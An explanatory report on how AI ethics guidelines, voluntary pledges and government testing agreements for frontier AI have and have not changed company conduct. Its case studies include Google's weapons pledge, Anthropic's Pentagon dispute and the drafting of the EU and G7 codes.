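# Ethical guidelines and public-private partnerships for frontier AI: what they have and have not achieved

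## What are AI ethics guidelines and partnerships, and how are they supposed to work?

AI ethics guidelines are documents in which companies, governments and expert bodies state principles for developing or using artificial intelligence. Hundreds have appeared since about 2016. Since 2023, governments have also negotiated more specific promises with the companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at a given time. Companies have promised, for example, to test a model for dangerous abilities before release and to let outsiders examine it. The guidelines and promises rarely include penalties for breaking them.

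Lawyers call such rules soft law. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University define soft law as a programme that creates substantial expectations which government cannot directly enforce. Courts, insurers and customers may still enforce it indirectly by penalising a company that ignores a guideline. Hard law is the legislation and regulation that governments back with legal duties and penalties.

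The usual argument for soft law is that it is faster to make than legislation. Marchant, in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), recalls discussions fifteen years earlier in which some participants insisted that only hard law could govern nanotechnology. By 2021 the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology. Soft law also crosses borders more easily than a statute, and its drafters can revise it in months. The lawyer Marco Pasqua makes a similar case in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, describing soft law as a place to try out ideas such as risk assessments before legislators fix them in a statute. Pasqua also concedes that a company under enough commercial pressure can ignore a voluntary rule.

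### Who promises what, and to whom

The instruments differ in who makes the promise, who receives it, and how easily an outsider could tell whether the promiser kept it.

| Instrument | Who promises | To whom | How specific | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Governments, companies or expert bodies | The public at large | Values, seldom acts or dates | OECD AI Principles (2019) |
| Company policy | One company | Its staff, users and the public | Can name tests and danger levels, but the company can rewrite it | A safety framework |
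| Pledge to government | Several named companies | One or more governments | Named acts, often with qualifying phrases | White House commitments (2023) |
| Code of practice | Companies that choose to sign | A regulator or public body | Detailed measures, sometimes tied to a law | EU code for general-purpose AI (2025) |
| Testing agreement | A company and a government agency | Each other | Access to particular models | Agreements with CAISI (2026) |

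A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches stated danger levels. Pledges to governments are voluntary commitments, which are specific public promises that a named company has no legal duty to keep. A signatory is a company that has publicly agreed to a commitment or code. Testing agreements provide for pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model before its public release. A company can also do this testing alone or with private outsiders. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is the government's model-testing body.

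A public-private partnership is an arrangement in which government and companies jointly write rules, test models or share information. A testing agreement is a clear example, but principles that a company writes for itself do not count, even if its managers often consult officials.

### From the Partnership on AI to the accords of 2026

Technology companies including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Facebook and IBM set up the Partnership on AI, which published its tenets in 2016. It issues guidance on responsible practice but, as Pasqua points out, has no supervisory authority. OpenAI's charter and Google's AI principles followed in 2018. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles, which it updated in 2024. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for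 education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021 and requires its member states to report periodically on what they have done to implement it.

These documents were mostly addressed to everyone. From 2023, named companies began making promises to specific recipients. Leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House that year, and the G7 group of large democracies issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. At Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In 2025, the EU introduced a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

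In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let CAISI examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In September, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

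The latest addition is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November. The Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

The wording of the Paris Call makes some of its pledges weaker than others. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training. They also commit to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company that already admits some outside testers may not have to change anything. They only "acknowledge" the risk that safeguards can be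 stripped from models anyone can download. The text sets no deadlines, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

### What the surveys of the field counted

Two surveys cover the AI ethics guidelines published by 2019, before governments began collecting pledges about frontier models. In the better known, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, looked for documents that took an ethical position on AI. No central register existed, so they took 27 documents from online collections of links, 28 from web searches and 17 from citations in documents they already had, then added 12 that they found by 23 April 2019, for a total of 84. Private companies had issued 19 of the 84 and government agencies 18.

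One researcher then tagged passages throughout the texts. Of the 3,457 tags, 1,180 concerned ethical principles, and two researchers sorted these into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, privacy in 47, and solidarity in six.

Those counts reflect some consensus, but a document counts towards "transparency" whether it contains a passing mention or a page of duties. When Jobin and colleagues read the passages closely, they found less agreement. Some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted them to disclose a system's limits, how they use data or how much they invest. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, while private companies mostly proposed technical fixes. Many documents called for responsibility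 but few defined it, and those named as responsible ranged from individual designers to "industry". The documents also left unclear which principle should take priority when two conflict and who should enforce any of them.

The sample is also skewed by language and geography. The researchers could read five European languages, and more than a third of the documents came from the United States and United Kingdom. No African or South American country had issued a document of its own.

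Gutierrez and Marchant, of Arizona State University, conducted a broader survey. They found 634 programmes that met the definition of soft law, dealt with the governance of AI, and dated from before the end of 2019. *Soft law 2.0*, an account of the project on the OECD's AI policy site, lists them by type: 344 recommendations or strategies, 158 sets of principles, 60 standards, 23 professional guidelines or codes of conduct, 21 partnerships, 16 certification or voluntary programmes, and 12 voluntary moratoria or bans. Partnerships made up about 3 percent of the total. Governments used soft law heavily, and the public sector alone created 36 percent of the programmes.

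Roughly 200 of the 634 programmes had a publicly disclosed provision of any kind for implementation or enforcement. Brookings published the share as about 30 percent, and Marchant (2023), in *Regulating Machine Learning*, gives it as 31 percent. This was a low standard, because the qualifying mechanisms ranged from third-party verification down to staff training, a budget line or a "champion" inside the organisation.

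The figure could err in either direction, because an organisation may have an internal procedure it never published or describe a committee that never meets. The collection also stops in 2019, so it cannot show whether later pledges to governments are any better equipped.

### How a rule without penalties could change conduct

*Soft law 2.0* puts incentives before mechanisms because a company needs a reason to comply before it will set up a committee or pay for an audit. The possible reasons differ considerably, and each would need different evidence to show that it was influencing the company.

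One way guidelines are supposed to work is by creating shared expectations. An engineer who wants another month of testing can then point to a text that competitors have also accepted, instead of relying only on their own opinion. This can work only if two readers would agree on whether a company has met the rule, which is hard when the rule uses a word like "transparency". If it does work, companies that used to do different things should begin to do what the guideline describes, and their staff should cite it when they make decisions. Pasqua notes that by 2025 an OECD database listed more than 900 national AI policies and initiatives aligned with the organisation's principles. This shows that governments have adopted the vocabulary, but not whether any developer tests a model differently as a result.

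**Reputation.** A company that breaks a public promise may lose customers, recruits or investors if people notice and care. Independent certification, rankings and monitoring are meant to make breaches easier to notice. Convincing evidence that reputation works would include a documented breach, a loss to the company that followed, and a correction. Reputation works best when a gatekeeper enforces the standards. Marchant's Carnegie Council article gives the example of stem cell research, where scientists who want to publish in the top journals must show that they followed the field's agreed standards. Insurers could play a similar role by refusing to cover AI companies that ignore accepted practice. If they were doing so, we would expect to find refusals, or at least policies with conditions attached.

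Joint pledges are supposed to work partly through peer pressure. A developer that spends six weeks on testing loses six weeks to a rival that does not, and a joint pledge can reassure each company that the others will accept the same delay. If so, laggards should adopt the same practices soon after the leaders do, signatories should object when one of them breaks the pledge, and the arrangement should weaken when a large developer stays outside it. AI is a harder case than most. Companies readily follow a standard that lets their products work together, since each gains from it, but Marchant observes that AI guidelines often call for conduct that reduces profits, such as not deploying ways to manipulate people.

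**Information given to government.** Officials who examine a model before release may find a danger that the developer missed, or learn early what they will soon have to defend against. The number of models tested shows only how much testing was done. The mechanism has worked when someone can trace a delayed release, an added safeguard or a change in the government's own preparations to the testers' findings.

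**The threat of regulation.** *Soft law 2.0* recounts how video game publishers created their own age-rating system to keep government out of their sector. Companies may keep AI promises for the same reason, and Basu noticed that the September 2026 accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". If fear of legislation drives compliance, companies should promise more and do more while a bill is advancing, and less once it dies. But Jobin and colleagues cite critics who suspect companies of using ethics documents to escape regulation altogether. Even if a pledge achieves the companies' aim of heading off a law, it works for the public only if they then behave about as well as the law would have made them.

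Voluntary guidelines can later be adopted into law. Pasqua traces the AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to the European expert group's 2019 guidelines. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) cite a contributor's example from the United States, where several federal agencies built binding requirements on a voluntary cybersecurity framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Even without new legislation, courts can hold a company liable for damage because it departed from principles its industry had come to accept. A resemblance between a guideline and a statute is weak evidence that the guideline influenced the law, since both sets of drafters may have drawn on the same older ideas. Better evidence would be a drafting record showing that legislators took up the guideline's wording, followed by a change in what the regulated companies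 do.

### Four levels of evidence, with an invented pledge

Suppose ten companies build frontier models, and a government invites all of them to sign a pledge. Before each release, a company that signs would give an outside laboratory three weeks to test whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and would publish a summary of the test. Five companies sign.

The signatures are the lowest level of evidence. They establish what the five have said they will do.

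A reviewer then reads what each company has published and awards one point each for the laboratory's name, the dates and the summary. The total is a disclosure score, which measures how much public evidence a company gives that it keeps its promises. The score does not directly measure conduct, so a company that runs the full three weeks of testing but publishes nothing scores zero, while one that publishes a polished summary of a hurried test may score fairly well.

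The third level is a change in practice. To assess this, the reviewer has to know what the company did before the pledge as well as after it, because a company that had always given the laboratory three weeks has kept its word without changing anything.

The fourth level is a change that happened because of the pledge, and it is much the hardest to establish. Imagine that the reviewer somehow learns exactly which companies ran the test:

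| | Ran the test before the pledge | Ran the test after the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Five signatories | 4 | 5 |
| Five non-signatories | 1 | 2 |

In the right-hand column, every signatory tests and most of the other companies don't, but this difference reflects which companies chose to sign, not an effect of the pledge. Before anybody signed, the number of future signatories that tested was already three higher than the number of other companies that did, and the gap is still three. Careful companies signed the pledge because it required little change from them.

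Only one signatory started testing. To show that the pledge caused this change, the reviewer needs to know what the company would have done without it. The non-signatories in the table offer a rough comparison, and one of them also started testing. Perhaps a large customer had begun to demand the test from every company, in which case the pledge had no effect. Or perhaps the non-signatory was embarrassed by its rivals' promise, in which case the pledge changed both companies and the comparison hides its effect on each.

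Ten companies are too few to show statistically which of these explanations is right, so the reviewer would have to look at dates, contracts and internal records, and talk to the people who made the decision. If the company had booked the laboratory a month before anyone proposed the pledge, the pledge deserves no credit for the test. If a manager had twice refused to pay for the test and then agreed the week after the signing, the pledge probably deserves much of the credit.

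## Do ethical principles change what developers and companies decide?

The most direct way to find out whether a code of ethics changes decisions is to show it to a randomly chosen group and compare their choices with those of people who haven't seen it. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) used this method to test the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and, through a paid survey company, 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, and showed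 them a short version with a link to the full text.

Everyone then read eleven short dilemmas, most of them adapted from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any of the dilemmas. One dilemma resembled Volkswagen's "Dieselgate" scandal, in which software cut a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics chose to write the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

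The study makes a very large effect unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. With groups of 49 and 56, it would miss a real difference of nearly 20 percentage points about half the time. On the dilemma about a duty to report, 71 percent of the professionals with the code picked one of the options, compared with 59 percent of those without it. A gap of that size would matter across a whole profession, but chance could easily produce it in a sample this small. The code also could not have improved answers to some dilemmas by much. For example, 59 of the 63 students already chose to stay late at work rather than copy company data onto a personal drive.

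The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the code's text adds to a general reminder. It also measured only what people said they would do. McNamara and colleagues had first tried asking people about their own past decisions, but some could not recall any and others seemed uncomfortable discussing them. People probably choose more ethically on a questionnaire than they would at work, under pressure from deadlines and managers. The questionnaire also cannot show whether a code helps an employee refuse an order.

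In a more encouraging side result, all 19 students who recognised the Dieselgate story declined to write the cheating software, a statistically significant difference from their classmates. But the study did not randomly assign who knew the story, so those 19 may already have been more interested in corporate misconduct.

Research on ethical codes in other occupations gives mixed results. A meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) cited in Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

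### What staff report from inside companies

Few researchers have followed up with experiments. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners. Only two used a controlled experiment, and 106 used interviews, the main method. Most of the evidence since 2018 therefore consists of what staff tell researchers about their own work, and staff who agree to interviews probably care about ethics more than their colleagues do. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research.

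The interviews suggest that practice has changed. In the earlier studies, developers typically tested a system for unfair treatment of different groups after a public scandal, or because one employee insisted on it. Since 2023, many practitioners have described established in-house procedures, and some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they reported that ethics had become a more important issue in their field.

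It is harder to say how much of this the principles caused. Many practitioners said they first took the subject seriously when their company issued an internal policy. Europeans more often credited the EU's data protection law. The best evidence that a non-binding document had an effect comes from Australia, where researchers found that the government's AI ethics principles had shaped practitioners' awareness of the subject, though this does not show that the principles changed decisions. In more than 120 of the 161 studies, researchers found that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other development, and in more than 100 they found the available guidelines and tools too abstract to apply. Staff said they had to fit their checks into a schedule the product team had already set, which often left time for only a superficial look.

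Companies that use AI may have even less idea whether their principles work. In June 2026 the Institute of Business Ethics, a British charity, and Acteon, a training company, published interviews with senior leaders in ethics, AI and technology. According to Checkpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don’t Always Change Behaviour* (2026), some of the leaders recognised that they had no clear way to verify how their employees were using generative AI. A company that cannot check this cannot know whether its principles have changed employees' behaviour. Many leaders also saw too little training in how to think critically about AI output, though Acteon, as a training company, has an obvious interest in that finding.

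When a company has ethical principles but no procedures for applying them, the work falls to the employees who care most. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) found emotional and moral fatigue among AI professionals whose standards clashed with their employer's incentives. It recommends adding explicit steps for ethical work to design and evaluation, so that this work no longer depends on the resolve of a few isolated people.

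### Mittelstadt's argument, seven years on

By 2019, many AI ethics initiatives had settled on principles close to those of medical ethics, such as respecting autonomy and preventing harm. Brent Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that such principles accomplish little on their own because AI development lacked the supports that make them work in medicine. Doctors share an aim and owe legal duties to their patients, and their profession has a long history, tested methods for applying principles to cases, and the power to punish those who break them.

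The argument about common aims has held up well. A doctor and a patient broadly want the same thing, while a company's developers owe their main duty to its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users or the public. Some AI companies have since adopted a legal form meant to reduce this conflict. Anthropic, for instance, is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. But users cannot sue to enforce that balance, so the directors' duty falls well short of what a doctor owes a patient. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, employees often met resistance from leadership when responsible-AI work would cost money or delay a launch.

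AI developers have somewhat more professional history to draw on than in 2019, when the field had no tradition comparable to medicine's and no agreed picture of what a good developer does. Medicine developed many of its norms in response to atrocities. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American research rules followed the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Since 2019, AI companies have created jobs such as responsible-AI engineer and AI ethics specialist, and people in them have begun to share methods. But their teams are often understaffed, and some of the jobs are insecure. Developers also may still never see the people their decisions harm, a difficulty Mittelstadt pointed out.

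Later developments have most weakened the claim that AI lacks methods for putting principles into practice. Developers now have toolkits for measuring unfairness, standard forms for documenting models, and checklists that teams adapt to their own products. They can also write principles directly into their tools. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao and Banyongrakkul, 2026) examined 40,079 files that developers had written to instruct AI coding agents and found statements related to ethics in 39.4 percent of them, mostly about accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability. These statements mainly concerned developers and others involved in the software project, whereas public ethics frameworks aim to protect society and end users. The count does not show whether the agents followed the instructions.

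Better tools have not settled the disagreements that Mittelstadt thought vague principles obscured. "Fairness" has several definitions that can conflict, and somebody has to choose between them. In a 2023 study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them all, then picked measures that made their model look fair. In another study, participants tried to remove bias against women by deleting the data on sex, which can leave the bias in place because other data often reveal a person's sex.

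Mittelstadt's point about accountability still holds for the profession, but less so for the law. The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code, but the member can keep working because the job requires no licence. Practitioners have found that they can get staff and money by citing the threat of regulation. They use the EU's data protection law and its AI Act to persuade managers that a company must do ethical work to sell in a regulated market. Mittelstadt wrote that the principled approach would count as a success if it led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users.

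These changes suggest that a shortage of methods was never the main obstacle. Methods have improved a great deal since 2019, but staff still report that the work loses out to deadlines. Commercial incentives and weak enforcement explain this better than a lack of methods does. This explanation fits the meta-analysis and Mittelstadt's title, where he claims only that principles *alone* are not enough.

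### Ethics washing, and the case for having principles anyway

Some critics go further and argue that many companies never meant their principles to change anything. They call it "ethics washing" when a company advertises its principles to appear responsible while carrying on much as before. The legal scholar Angela Daly told Tech Monitor (2021) that one suspected motive is to avoid regulation. Mittelstadt observes that a developer can sign an unenforceable code without giving anything up and improve its reputation immediately.

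Several of the studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues describe companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, or followed ethical practices only where these suited the business. Some practitioners feared that their work was becoming box-ticking. Motives are hard to establish from outside, though, and a company can want both good publicity and a safer product.

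Defenders of principles reply that once a company has published a standard, other people can use it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) concedes that AI principles are vague and offer little accountability, but builds an audit around them. Before a product's release, the company's auditors ask how it could fail each declared principle and look for evidence of such failures. McNamara and colleagues note from earlier research on business ethics that a code can also help an employee decline unethical work.

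Both uses depend on people the company pays, and invoking a principle can damage their careers. Mittelstadt cites reports that organisers of a staff walkout at Google accused the company of demoting and sidelining them afterwards. Some researchers therefore want staff to have a protected way to raise concerns outside the company.

A company may publish a principle to improve its image and later find its own engineers quoting it to management. The important question is whether anyone has successfully invoked a principle against something the company wanted to do. Military contracts are a good place to look, because refusing one usually means turning down a lot of money and a powerful customer.

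### Google's pledge not to build weapons

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In the spring of 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. They invoked the company's old motto, "Don't be evil", and demanded that Google cancel the project and adopt a policy of never building "warfare technology". On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

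Pichai published Google's AI principles six days later. The company promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose principal purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The promise was narrower than what the employees had asked for, and Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

Google decided to leave Maven before it published the pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused that decision. Pressure from staff is the more likely cause, and the principle they appealed to, "Don't be evil", was vaguer than almost anything in the ethics guidelines of the time. Mittelstadt wrote the next year that the protests gave "some cause for hope", but that nobody's vital interests should depend on developers' personal convictions.

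The decision that the pledge most plausibly changed was Google's withdrawal in October 2018 from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles, and that it lacked government certifications for parts of the work. Without the principles, it might have bid anyway, perhaps with a partner, or it might have withdrawn over the certifications alone. Any reluctance to supply the military with cloud services had ended by 2022, when Google became one of four companies to share a successor contract worth up to $9 billion.

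On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, defended the change in a blog post, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. In the revised principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer ruled out weapons.

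Google's management could drop the pledge without anyone's permission. The pledge was not part of a contract or a law, so no one could sue to enforce it. Employees had forced the company out of one contract in 2018, but they had no power to make management keep the pledge.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

Anthropic's limits were harder to ignore because they were part of its terms with the customer. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), and the two sides signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. The Pentagon then sought access to Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation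 of Anthropic* (2026), while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

When the talks failed, the government went much further than cancelling the contract. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later described these actions in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

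A supply-chain designation lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because its products might expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government typically reserves this label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

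The Pentagon had made two designations under two different laws, so Anthropic (2026) had to challenge them in two courts.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation (26 March) | Refused to suspend the designation (8 April) |
| Main ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

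The government argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic. At a July hearing covered by Lawfare, it said that hidden restrictions reflecting the company's "private view of morality" could endanger soldiers and civilians. Lin rejected this argument. She wrote that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and had no real basis for thinking that the company would sabotage its own model. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

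Two of the three appeals judges disagreed. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), they found that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute gave the Pentagon enough evidence to conclude that the model could be unreliable in military operations. They also rejected the free speech and due process claims, so the two courts differ on more than the wording of two statutes. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

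The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it cannot enforce the designation that Lin struck down. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

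Neither side disputes that the Pentagon may buy its AI elsewhere. Lin's ruling left it free to choose another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reported, and Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges that the government could decline to buy Claude. They disagree about how heavily the government may punish a company for saying no. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The judges who refused to suspend the designation in April called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and gave more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict.

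Security Boulevard's *AI Governance by Terms of Service is Not Governance at All* (2026) predicted that a rational company under such pressure would relax its limits, since it can amend or waive its own terms at any time. Google's retreat in 2025 fits that prediction. Anthropic has so far held out, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting it. But Anthropic's management can still rewrite the company's other promises, and in February 2026, the month the dispute became public, it dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally.

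The government has therefore made it expensive for Anthropic to keep its principle but has not been able to remove it. At Google, by contrast, the people who wrote the rule also abolished it. Anthropic's principle still offers only limited protection to people whom autonomous weapons or mass surveillance might harm, because the company's terms cover only its own models and the Pentagon can look for a supplier with fewer restrictions.

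## Who writes the guidelines, and what does company participation change?

Google could delete its weapons pledge in 2025 because it had written the pledge alone. Most of the better-known guidelines have several authors, and companies usually take some part in writing them. How much companies can change a guideline depends on who drafts it, who may comment on it, and who can block it.

| Document | Who drafted it | Who could comment | Who could block it |
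|---|---|---|---|
| EU ethics guidelines (2019) | 52 experts chosen by the European Commission, half of them from industry | Anyone, for six weeks | In practice a determined minority of the experts, who worked by consensus |
| Hiroshima code (2023) | G7 governments | Companies and others whom the governments consulted | Any G7 government |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | 13 outside experts appointed by the Commission | Nearly 400 organisations, with extra workshops for model developers | The Commission and member states; large developers could refuse to sign |
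| Chinese AI safety commitments (2024) | An industry alliance with close ties to government | Mainly its members | Unclear from outside |

In the newest case, King Charles III invited AI developers to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that organises conferences on British-American relations, drafted ten principles. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (4 December 2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories after two months of negotiation. Unless Ditchley releases its earlier drafts, nobody outside the talks can tell what the companies had removed. The two European documents are more useful for studying company influence, because earlier versions of both became public.

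### The EU expert group and its red lines

The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and gave it nine months to write ethics guidelines. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, 23 of the 52 members came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and lobby associations brought the industry total to 26. Only four members were experts in ethics. Ten represented organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Some companies had more than one connection to the group. SAP had its own expert, its trade association had another, and the group's chairman sat on SAP's supervisory board.

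The group's rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, argues in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that this stopped any one set of members from imposing its views. But a consensus rule makes it easier to remove a passage than to keep it, since a few members who reject it can hold up the whole document.

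Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, had the job of defining "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He worked with an industry member, Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. After several workshops they proposed a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that disguise what they are. Metzinger says that many of the industry members then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the document. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, gave Klöver and Fanta a similar account. She singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

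The drafts support much of this. The law firm Freshfields noted at the time that a leaked early version had a section called "Red Lines", listing applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published that December, calls the areas on Metzinger and Bergmann's list "critical concerns", below a note that members could not agree how far they raised concerns at all. Conditions had mostly replaced the language of prohibition. Under the draft, for example, an authority that scored citizens within a limited field should use a transparent procedure and ideally let them opt out. The group made these changes before the public consultation opened, so the roughly 500 outside comments could not have prompted them.

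In slides for a European Parliament panel in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) called the EU guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and complained that no non-negotiable red lines were left. He was nearly right. The final version, published that April, contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", though it does state that some fundamental rights are absolute and that a system should not go ahead in a form for which no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. But it leaves developers to judge when they have reached that point, which a named prohibition would not have done.

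Industry was not behind every deletion. The December draft had a subsection on longer-term concerns, including artificial consciousness and AI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed, and only a footnote survived. Smuha recalls that members argued over this until the last hour of their last meeting, and that their positions often did not match the interests they represented. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, describes working with Metzinger on passages that were also left out of the final version.

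Metzinger concluded that companies were using a long debate about ethics to delay legislation, but he still signed the guidelines. Every member had the right to publish a dissent, and none did. In *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject. If the companies were trying to delay legislation, they did not succeed for long. In June 2019 the same group, with the same industry members, advised the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" and to consider compulsory audits of high-impact systems. The AI Act later banned some forms of social scoring, one of the uses on the original list.

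### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

Governments wrote the Hiroshima code, a list of eleven actions that the G7 issued in October 2023. Businesses had a more direct part in designing the follow-up. The G7 Italian Presidency (2024) asked the OECD for ways to monitor whether organisations were applying the code. The OECD then designed a reporting framework with experts from government, business, academia and civil society, tried it out in mid-2024 and launched it in February 2025, according to its *Shaping trustworthy AI*.

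The framework is a questionnaire that organisations fill in about themselves. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, it covers seven areas: risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication (ways of marking AI-generated material), safety research, and the advancement of human and global interests. The OECD publishes the answers in full under each organisation's name. CADE notes that being listed is neither an endorsement nor a certification.

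At the launch, 13 companies promised to report, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). Six were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The other seven were Japanese, including Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank, which probably reflects Japan's role in starting the process. The list did not include Meta, xAI or any European company.

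The OECD published 19 reports in April 2025, and the first round eventually produced 25. Fewer than 25 frontier developers took part, because the filers also included advisory firms, telecommunications companies, and research and educational institutions. In September the OECD analysed the reports and found that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate their systems (Zawya, *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, 2025).

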